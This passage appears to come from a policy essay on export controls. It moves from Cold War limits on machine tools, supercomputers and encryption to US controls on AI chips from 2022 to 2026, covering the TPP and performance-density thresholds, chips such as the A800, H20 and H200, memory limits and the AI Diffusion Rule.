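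MTOPS, the measure used to control supercomputers, is the best example of one that no longer tracked the danger. It overstated the performance of cheap processors, understated that of vector machines, and did not capture clusters. But flaws in a measure mainly led officials to change the form of a control. They replaced MTOPS with a formula that still covered vector machines, and they replaced key length with a test of who the customer was. For machine tools, they kept counting axes for years, although toolmakers had told them that accuracy mattered more.

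The effect of the Cold War's end on the controls is clearest in the machine tool talks of 1990. Kuttner writes that CoCom had not revised its technical limits for machine tools since 1974. They covered tools accurate to plus or minus ten micrometres, roughly what the Pentagon then thought Soviet industry could manage. Factories had long since adopted more accurate machines, but changing the list required every member's consent, and the United States often refused.

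After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Germany threatened to leave CoCom unless it loosened the limits on machine tools and computers. In June 1990 the members agreed to let Eastern Europe buy machine tools accurate to between two and four micrometres, depending on the type, and to draw up a shorter "Core List" of sensitive goods. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that armies depend on such industrial goods too. Foreign firms' sales of good machine tools throughout the 1980s had not persuaded CoCom to relax its limits, so the political change very probably determined when it did.

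The Soviet collapse explains the relaxation of the computer and encryption controls less well. The computer limit first rose sharply in 1993–94, but its steepest increases came from 1999 onwards, when officials were worried about China. The White House proposed the Clipper chip after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The collapse did contribute indirectly, by leading to the end of CoCom in 1994, which removed each member's veto over the others' sales.

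### Higher limits and wider exceptions

Governments usually relaxed these controls by changing limits or licensing rules, and rarely by taking a good off the list. CoCom's members moved the accuracy limit for machine tools, presidents raised the computer limit, and the Clinton administration let companies export strong encryption under a licence exception. In 2006 the US government still controlled fast computers and still sorted countries into tiers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the latest change to the computer limit did not fully meet the legal requirements, a problem earlier audits had also found.

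Officials kept more power this way, because they could tighten a limit or an exception without asking Congress for a new law. They could also refuse exports that the rules allowed. Kuttner describes a consortium that was building a factory in Hungary to make moulded plastic goods. A week after the June 1990 agreement, it asked to import American machine tools well within the new limits, and the Pentagon turned it down.

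Some proposals would have made relaxation automatic. Around 1990 the chipmaker Intel suggested that outside CoCom, officials should treat a machine as a supercomputer only if it ran at more than 25 per cent of the speed of the fastest computer in commercial service. That limit would have risen with the technology while keeping the most powerful machines under control. Congress passed a bill that would have updated performance limits every year and given controls an expiry date. President Bush vetoed it in November 1990 because of an unrelated section on chemical weapons, but he put most of its export provisions into effect by executive order. His successors nevertheless raised the computer limit one decision at a time.

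### Lewis: damage at home and new competitors

James Lewis makes the broadest case that such controls backfire. In *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over selling that Nvidia chip to China, he discusses six technologies: machine tools, communications satellites, encryption, computer chips, imaging satellites and drones. He argues that in each case American companies gave up a lead and foreign competitors grew, while the controls did little to weaken opponents.

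Satellites are Lewis's best example. China launched American-made satellites until the late 1990s, when the United States tightened its rules because it feared Chinese engineers were learning from them. European companies then designed out American parts and advertised satellites free of American arms export rules. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* puts the American share of the commercial satellite market at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites a fall from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. The figures differ considerably, but both show a steep loss. Lewis mentions that the European Union also subsidised its component makers, so the American rules were not the only cause.

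His machine tool example is weaker, because the industry was in decline before the Toshiba sale became public. Finegold, Brendley and colleagues (1994) report in *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* that the United States was the world's largest producer at the start of the 1980s and made less than half as much as Japan or Germany by the end of the decade. CoCom's technical limits did not change until 1990, so any tightening after the sale came from stricter enforcement or from rules that only the United States applied. Alexander (1990), in *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, attributes the decline to a long fall in domestic demand, made worse by recession and foreign competition. Even American Machinist, a trade magazine that wanted looser rules, accepted that export controls were not the only reason American toolmakers lost ground in China.

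Lewis says that foreign firms were displacing American software makers under the encryption controls, and that the Americans became dominant once the controls ended. The German company Brokat, with its bank software, is consistent with the first claim. If the Americans did become dominant afterward, the damage was easy to repair, so encryption is weak evidence that controls cause permanent losses.

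The claim that controls create competitors has some support. Lewis points to Turkey, which built its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any. Kuttner reports that Israel, India and Brazil were developing supercomputers around 1990, Israel because it could not buy an American one. But a new competitor may take a long time to become a strong one. India's best machine in 1998 was slower than ordinary desktop computers in 2004.

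Estimates of the total cost vary widely. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies put it at $9.3 billion a year, most of it in trade between friendly countries. Kuttner thought this too low, because the losses fell on the newest products. A former sales manager at the lathe maker Hardinge told him that licensing delays had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in exports, although the company had never lost a licence appeal. That is hard to reconcile with Van Atta and colleagues' later estimate of roughly $50 million a year for the whole machine tool industry. The rules had loosened by then, which may explain some of the difference, but salespeople also have reason to blame the government for lost orders.

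Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's weapons programmes more expensive and the resulting weapons worse. He thinks this effect is too small to justify the damage at home, but he doesn't estimate either the effect or the damage.

### Lind and Mastanduno: lists that grow and leak

Lind and Mastanduno focus on why controls weaken over time. They say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow list of militarily important goods, but ran into trouble when the list grew.

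They give three reasons for the growth. A rival's civilian economy supports its army, so officials can always find a military reason to control another civilian product. The Bucy report of 1976 argued for controlling ordinary computers because they improved Soviet users' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the goods, such as the trial of a dissident. And members of Congress gained by publicising sales that had gone wrong, which made officials cautious. According to Kuttner, the Pentagon asked CoCom to add 100 items in 1982, and the other members accepted 58.

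A longer list of controlled goods is harder to enforce, and it gives allies more reasons to ask for exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom approved thousands of exceptions each year. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The Soviet government also stole a great deal of Western technology. In 1963 the KGB set up a section to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were doing this work. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. The National Academies panel thought that espionage accounted for many of the worst losses, including a radar that detects low-flying aircraft, and that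 export controls do little against spies. Such losses are weak evidence against licensing, since they could happen even if the licensing office made no mistakes.

Lind and Mastanduno's last point concerns allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that contained American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and the Soviet Union was hardly affected.

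CoCom shortened its list after 1990, and American officials later loosened the rules on computers and encryption, so control lists do not always grow. Lind and Mastanduno's own examples suggest that lists grow when a government is frightened, as after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and shrink when relations improve or exporters gain influence.

### Did CoCom keep the Soviet bloc behind?

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that for practical purposes CoCom "worked", though they later call its results mixed. Their strongest evidence is about how the Soviet Union allocated Western computers, not about what CoCom achieved. Soviet archives show ministries and intelligence agencies competing for the same computers. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be after one IBM machine. This suggests that the Soviet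 Union wasted much of what got through, which would have kept it behind with or without CoCom.

Better support comes from the economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and concluded that the embargo "probably" delayed the progress of the Soviet armed forces. Lind and Mastanduno report this conclusion, along with a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was not a neutral judge, because he had directed the Pentagon's export control work.

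Other American estimates of the lead disagree. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind, according to Merton, an American diplomat. The CIA mainly blamed Soviet management and thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor. These figures cannot show how much of the gap the controls caused.

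Soviet responses also suggest that the controls had an effect. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis, argues that changes in Western computer controls during the 1960s led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. Merton considers the Soviet government's hard lobbying against the controls perhaps the best indirect sign that they hurt. Governments sometimes object to restrictions for prestige, but Soviet officials would hardly have spent so much on smuggling and espionage if they could have bought the same goods freely.

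Lind and Mastanduno are closer to this view than their title suggests. They say CoCom plainly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but plausibly helped if the purpose was to preserve a Western lead. The evidence supports a delay of uncertain length, but not the stronger claim that CoCom was the main reason the Soviet bloc fell behind.

### Limits of the comparison

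Machine tools, supercomputers and encryption are famous partly because their controls ended in scandal or a public fight. Controls that lasted without controversy get less attention, and Lewis counts those on the know-how for military jet engine parts among the few successes. Since officials loosened all three, these cases can show how officials relax controls but not how often they do.

The three cases are also not independent tests. One government wrote most of the rules, and the main changes happened within about twelve years. In that time the Cold War ended, computers became cheap and the Internet spread, so it is hard to separate the effects of the four causes.

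We can't observe how Soviet industry would have developed under free trade with the West, so the best available evidence comes from goods that Western companies were allowed to sell. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but years later, in 1975, 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Soviet chemical plants bought Western equipment and remained dependent on foreign suppliers. Managers at one plant made a British exporter rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise. Soviet industry lagged even where it could buy what it wanted. It is less certain that it would have lagged as far in microchips if the West had sold them freely, because they were among the goods that Soviet buyers and spies tried hardest to get.

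## AI chips since 2022: how the controlled item is defined

In late summer 2022, Nvidia and AMD announced that the American government now required licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X chips to China. In October BIS published a rule that replaced the product names with measurements anyone could apply to any chip.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 for AI chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip came under 3A090 only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. BIS calculated performance by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800, and so did one doing 600 trillion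 on 8-bit numbers.

The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 16 gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, called the thresholds an almost exact match for the chip. BIS had set them just low enough to cover a product that Nvidia had been selling to ordinary cloud companies for two years.

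The two conditions together describe a chip suited to training large AI models, because training chips constantly pass results to each other and slow links leave fast processors waiting. BIS said it was worried about military decision-making, electronic warfare, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and mass surveillance, but none of these appears in the entry. When companies asked how the agency had defined artificial intelligence, Kendler (2022) replied in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

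Officials also saw a new purpose for the threshold. Presidents had kept raising the old MTOPS limit on computers. Kendler repeated the view of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the United States should stop settling for a relative advantage in advanced chips and keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim calls for a fixed limit even as chips improve. The 4,800 figure is still in the entry, and Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip from its Blackwell generation, scores 36,000.

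### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 had less than half the H100's 900 gigabytes a second. Both kept the processing performance of the originals. The H800 needed no licence even though its performance was more than three times the limit.

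Slower links reduce performance most when many chips work on one problem, and engineers can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, points out that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800 and H20 chips. IFP blames slow rule-making. Using link speed as a condition also deserves some of the blame, since even after a prompt ban on the H800, Nvidia would have been free to try another link speed.

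Link speed was also easy to misstate. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a maker could understate it or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer raised later. BIS's rule treated the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure as the true figure.

Gupta and Reddie found a different gap. The American company Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with all its computing and a good deal of memory on it, so for many tasks it hardly needs links to other chips. They concluded that Cerebras could export it without a licence. They had read BIS's two conditions as alternatives, but a chip had to meet both to be controlled. The gap was therefore wider than they thought, because a chip with slow links fell outside the entry however much processing power it had.

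### Total processing performance

In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, the agency dropped the link-speed condition and rewrote the measure of performance. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS thought about issuing a practitioner's guide, as it had for the 2006 computer formula, but decided to simplify the calculation instead. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), is

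TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these steps are most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. It uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, and if the chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

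Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and BIS counts only dense matrices, where there are no zeros to skip. The dense figure is half as large, 989.5 trillion operations or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368. The B200 does 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000.

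| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | TPP per mm² | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

Like MTOPS, TPP is a theoretical peak that a chip rarely reaches. Gupta and Reddie wanted BIS to look at particular kinds of AI model and at results from MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests. Such results are closer to what a buyer cares about, but they depend on software that the buyer can improve after delivery, and a company that wants a low score has an incentive not to try hard. By contrast, an exporter can calculate a theoretical peak from the data sheet.

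### Why chip area became a parameter

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining smaller chips. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four chips, each would score 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four and connect them. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent the purchase of a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that were equally powerful when combined.

BIS responded with a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching cheap silicon made with older, planar ones. If the H100 were split into four, each piece would have a quarter of the performance and a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. BIS used the two measures to divide 3A090 into two parts.

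| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part a covers the chips that worried BIS most, and part b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models.

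According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. The plain limit of 4,800 also captures both chips once the link-speed condition is removed, so the density threshold matters for chips that nobody had yet built.

In 2006 BIS left most clusters out of its calculation, but in 2023 it assumed that every buyer would build one and rated the parts by how good a cluster they would make. When a company asked how 3A090 fitted with the older computer formula, BIS explained that the older formula adds up performance across several chips, while 3A090 applies to a single chip. On this view, a chip is strategic because of how much computing a buyer gets from each piece of silicon, which largely determines what a big cluster costs to build and run.

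Nvidia designed around these limits as well. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more falls outside the entry only if its density is under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmaking machines can print only about 860 square millimetres in one piece, so a single-piece chip has to stay below 2,400. The H20's TPP is 2,368, about 1 per cent under that limit. Between 1,600 and 2,400 the density has to stay under 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9 because Nvidia used the H100's full-sized piece of silicon with most of its computing capacity switched off. Nvidia's two smaller chips for China also fall outside the entry. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1, and the L2's TPP is under 1,600.

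The density limit did have some effect, because to sell the H20 Nvidia had to use as much silicon as an H100 contains for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. According to CSIS, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 went on sale in 2024 and needed no licence until April 2025.

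### Data-centre chips and gaming chips

Computer games and AI models both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a good graphics card is also a fairly good AI chip. The thresholds in the expanded 2023 entry would have covered more cards with each generation. BIS said it wanted to prevent this, so it exempted any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, provided its TPP is under 4,800.

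Gaming chips scoring 4,800 or more stayed in 3A090.a, but exporters could ship them to China after notifying the government. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) gives officials 25 days to decide whether a sale needs a licence. The same procedure applied to chips in part b. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300. Nvidia soon made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, which scores about 4,700 and is exempt because it falls below the 4,800 threshold.

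This part of the definition depends on the seller. Two chips with the same speed and area can be treated differently under the rule because one company advertises its chip to cloud providers and the other to gamers. BIS presumably accepted this because it cares where a chip is used, and when the chip leaves the factory, BIS can see how it is advertised but not where it will end up. The ceiling of 4,800 limits the damage if the advertising is misleading. BIS was not fully satisfied with the test and asked the public how to distinguish harmless chips more precisely.

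### Why memory mattered

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. It also has the H100's full link speed, which Nvidia no longer had any legal reason to reduce.

Memory speed limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must reread the model's internal numbers from memory. If those numbers fill 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and the H20 57 times, regardless of how fast either chip multiplies. Operators ease this limit by serving many users in one pass, but each user's conversation adds data that the chip must also keep rereading.

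IFP calculated in 2025 that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100. The H20's memory is faster by almost exactly the same ratio, so the figure is plausible for generating answers. It doesn't hold for reading a long prompt, which depends much more on how fast the chip multiplies.

When BIS wrote its first rules, inference was a less worrying use of chips than training. By 2025 companies were building reasoning models, which need far more inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Companies also used inference during development, to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. IFP argued that the H20 had therefore become a chip for building powerful models as well as running them. IFP was trying to stop an order for about 1.3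 million H20s worth more than $16 billion, but the technical point doesn't depend on its view of the sale.

BIS had some warning. A month before the 2023 rule, Gupta and Reddie wrote that transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, do few calculations for each piece of data they fetch and so rely heavily on memory speed. Earlier image-recognition models did many calculations on each piece, so a threshold based only on calculations suited them better.

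### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

AI chips use a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack 8 to 12 layers of memory, join them with thousands of vertical connections and mount the stack beside the processor. According to CSIS, modern HBM transfers 3,350 gigabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second of traditional memory. Three companies made nearly all HBM in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 per cent of the market, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9.

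In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to entry 3A090. It again based the threshold on density, this time the memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. CSIS writes that in practice the rule banned sales to China of HBM2E and all newer types. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors used stacks from Samsung. According to IFP, news of the plan leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei bought a year's supply in the meantime.

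The control covered memory stacks sold on their own but not memory already mounted beside a processor. An American company could therefore sell a Chinese buyer an H20 but not a stack of HBM2E, even though the H20's memory was newer and faster. IFP proposed that BIS either restrict any data-centre chip that came with controlled memory or add memory speed to the entry as a third parameter, which would be easier to adjust later.

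The government first acted by letter, as it had in 2022. Soon after IFP published its proposals, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, an end use the 2022 rule already restricted. IFP had calculated that a buyer would have to spread the 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres to stay under the supercomputer limit.

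### The limits of January 2026

BIS added memory speed to the published rules in January 2026 as part of a relaxation. It left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged and set a second group of limits well above them. Chips sold to China can qualify for case-by-case review only if they have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

BIS named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 scores 15,832 and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000, so it is just under both limits, much as the A100 was just over the 2022 limits. The B200 exceeds both current limits.

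In measuring memory speed, BIS counts all traffic between the processor and its working memory, whether the memory sits beside the processor or elsewhere on the board. A maker may leave out distant memory that the processor reaches over a link only if it counts that traffic as link speed, so all of the traffic is counted under one measure or the other. The applicant must report both speeds, along with memory capacity and peak power use, and must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. BIS dropped link speed as a threshold in 2023 but now requires applicants to report it.

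To qualify for the more lenient review, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, a condition that targets designs like the A800. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), interprets this as excluding designs made solely for export. A company can therefore no longer qualify by designing a new chip to fit within the limits.

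BIS also used TPP to measure quantity, capping an exporter's sales to China at half the combined TPP of the chips the exporter has shipped to American customers. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply. That is a much more modest aim than Sullivan's, and it makes a chip's strategic importance depend on what American customers already have.

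### Ordinary processors above the line

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked more than 900 products against the 2023 thresholds and found that some general-purpose processors (CPUs) had crossed them. Exporters could ship thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors to China only after notification. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors from the start-up Tachyum might need a full licence.

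BIS probably didn't intend 3A090 to cover CPUs. Its 2022 list of examples for the entry included graphics chips and many specialised types but not CPUs, which it did name in a separate entry for much weaker chips. CPUs crossed the 3A090 threshold because their makers had added units for multiplying matrices. Running an AI model on the CPU avoids the delay of moving data to a separate AI chip and makes the code simpler to write. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Intel's processors as an alternative to AI chips for running models.

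CSET calculates a CPU's TPP by multiplying the operations each core can do per tick of the clock, the number of cores, the clock speed and the bit length. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per tick. With all cores running at their boosted speed of 2.9 billion ticks a second, the result is

2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion = 380 trillion operations a second, and 380 × 8 = 3,040

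The processor's area is about 1,500 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2 and it belongs in 3A090.b. But at its base clock speed of 1.9 GHz, its TPP is only about 1,990, which puts it outside the entry. CSET complained that BIS had not told companies which speed to use, and the choice determines whether this processor needs any authorisation.

CSET didn't recommend simply exempting CPUs, because Chinese companies could then run their models on American CPUs and save their scarce AI chips for developing new models. But keeping the control could cost Intel sales, since nervous customers might switch to Chinese processors. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, though that figure covers all its products. It could also switch off the matrix units in CPUs sold there, as it once did with a similar feature in its desktop processors. Two of the people behind the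 study also advise a law firm on semiconductor policy, but the study gives arguments both for and against the control. CSET expects more CPUs to cross the control threshold each year, as ordinary computers did under the old MTOPS limit.

### What a chip factory can check

Foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other firms, have trouble applying any of these measures because they see a chip's layout rather than its data sheet. BIS therefore gave them two warning signs, more than 50 billion transistors and the use of high-bandwidth memory. CSET points out that these signs work poorly for CPUs, few of which use such memory, and it asked for a separate CPU sign.

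In 2025, after Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million pieces of advanced silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, BIS began requiring foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a. The presumption applies unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or the foundry can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways foundries and chip-packaging companies can overcome it. The classification of these chips therefore depends first on who designed them, and their TPP matters only if someone can prove it.

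## AI chips in 2025 and 2026: who may buy or rent them

BIS has left the main thresholds for AI chips where it set them in October 2023. Since then, American officials have argued mostly about who may buy or rent the chips. In less than two years, they drew up worldwide chip quotas and abandoned them, and banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China before allowing them again in return for a share of the revenue. They also opened the Chinese market to the much faster H200 and began to license the renting of chips in other countries.

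### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025 an exporter needed a licence to send an AI chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to a few dozen more, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS extended the requirement to the whole world in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, the number of chips a buyer could get depended mainly on where it was based.

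Companies based in 18 allied or partner economies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import unlimited chips. Buyers in arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. For everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s.

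BIS made exceptions for small buyers and trusted ones. An exporter could send any one customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. These chips did not count towards the country's cap. A cloud company based in the United States or an allied country could also get a general approval to build abroad. It had to keep no more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one capped country, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied group. American companies had to keep half in the United States.

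Officials had also sorted countries into tiers for supercomputers in 1996, but those tiers limited the speed of the computers each country could buy. The 2025 caps limited the number of chips, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. The cap would not have affected a Swiss hospital, but a company planning a huge training site in Switzerland would have reached it quickly.

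BIS also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. Weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights and the weights of private models no more powerful than the best published one. These exemptions in effect made foreign availability part of the definition. Exempting published weights also kept BIS out of the kind of free-speech dispute that controls on encryption source code had caused.

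### Objections, and eighteen months of limbo

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, told BIS that the rule was "poorly calibrated". BIS had said it was addressing only "the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI, but the association replied that the rule imposed a worldwide licensing regime, with country quotas, on mainstream products, regardless of how they were used or how few a customer had. It also objected that the same controls covered older chips already in use around the world.

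Both sides were partly right. The licence requirement covered every chip in the entry, but a company importing a thousand H100s a year could have used an exception. Such a company was more likely to face paperwork or a later change in the terms than a refusal. The quotas would have hurt countries and cloud companies that wanted large numbers of chips, the customers American chipmakers had hoped to sell to.

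Some of the affected governments were American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the group with unlimited access, so a German company could have bought chips freely while a Polish one would have faced a cap. The European Commission argued that selling chips to all its members was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a danger.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Biden administration's rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Officials complained that the Biden rule had downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

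The administration did not repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. One question was whether the foreign branch of a Chinese company still needed a licence. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). That requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule did not affect it.

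### The H20: banned, then sold for a share

In April 2025, a month before it shelved the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July officials told the company that they would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

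The H20 had not changed in those four months. The payment was also legally awkward, since Congress had forbidden officials to charge a fee for an export licence and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The larger objection is that a Chinese laboratory can do the same things with an H20 whether or not Nvidia pays 15 per cent of the price, so if the chip was dangerous in April, the payment did not reduce the danger.

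Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales themselves. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A seller of a general-purpose input would argue the same way, because it gains when many people build on its product. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives committee on China, objected that the ban had been right. So did a group of former security officials, who pointed to the H20's strength at inference.

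At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese officials wanted their companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. They too were treating chips as a strategic good, but by restricting imports.

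### The H200 and the American-customers-first conditions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 implemented the announcement through case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. The rule does not mention the 25 per cent.

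The money came from a 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips meant for American data centres. BIS allowed case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and required a laboratory to test samples there first. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States on its way to China, and the importer pays the duty. The Constitution forbids taxing the export but not the earlier import.

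BIS does not allow the sale to delay American orders, and it requires the exporter to show that the sale will not use up foundry capacity that could have made similar or better chips for Americans. Shipments to China are capped at half of what the exporter has already shipped to American customers, so the cap stops growing when those customers move on to newer chips. A company that had shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States could send at most 300,000 to China, regardless of demand there.

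In 2025 the Senate voted for the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American buyers first, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. The January conditions gave American buyers a comparable priority through regulation, and BIS can drop those conditions without Congress's approval.

The testing requirement addresses an older problem, that makers could understate a chip's speed. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. It chooses the samples itself and checks processing performance, memory speed, link speed and memory capacity against the application. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hard to believe for a form that covers American orders, foundry capacity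 and the buyer's security.

Even for chips inside China, the exporter also has to give BIS a list of the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. The Chinese buyer must limit the computing services it rents out.

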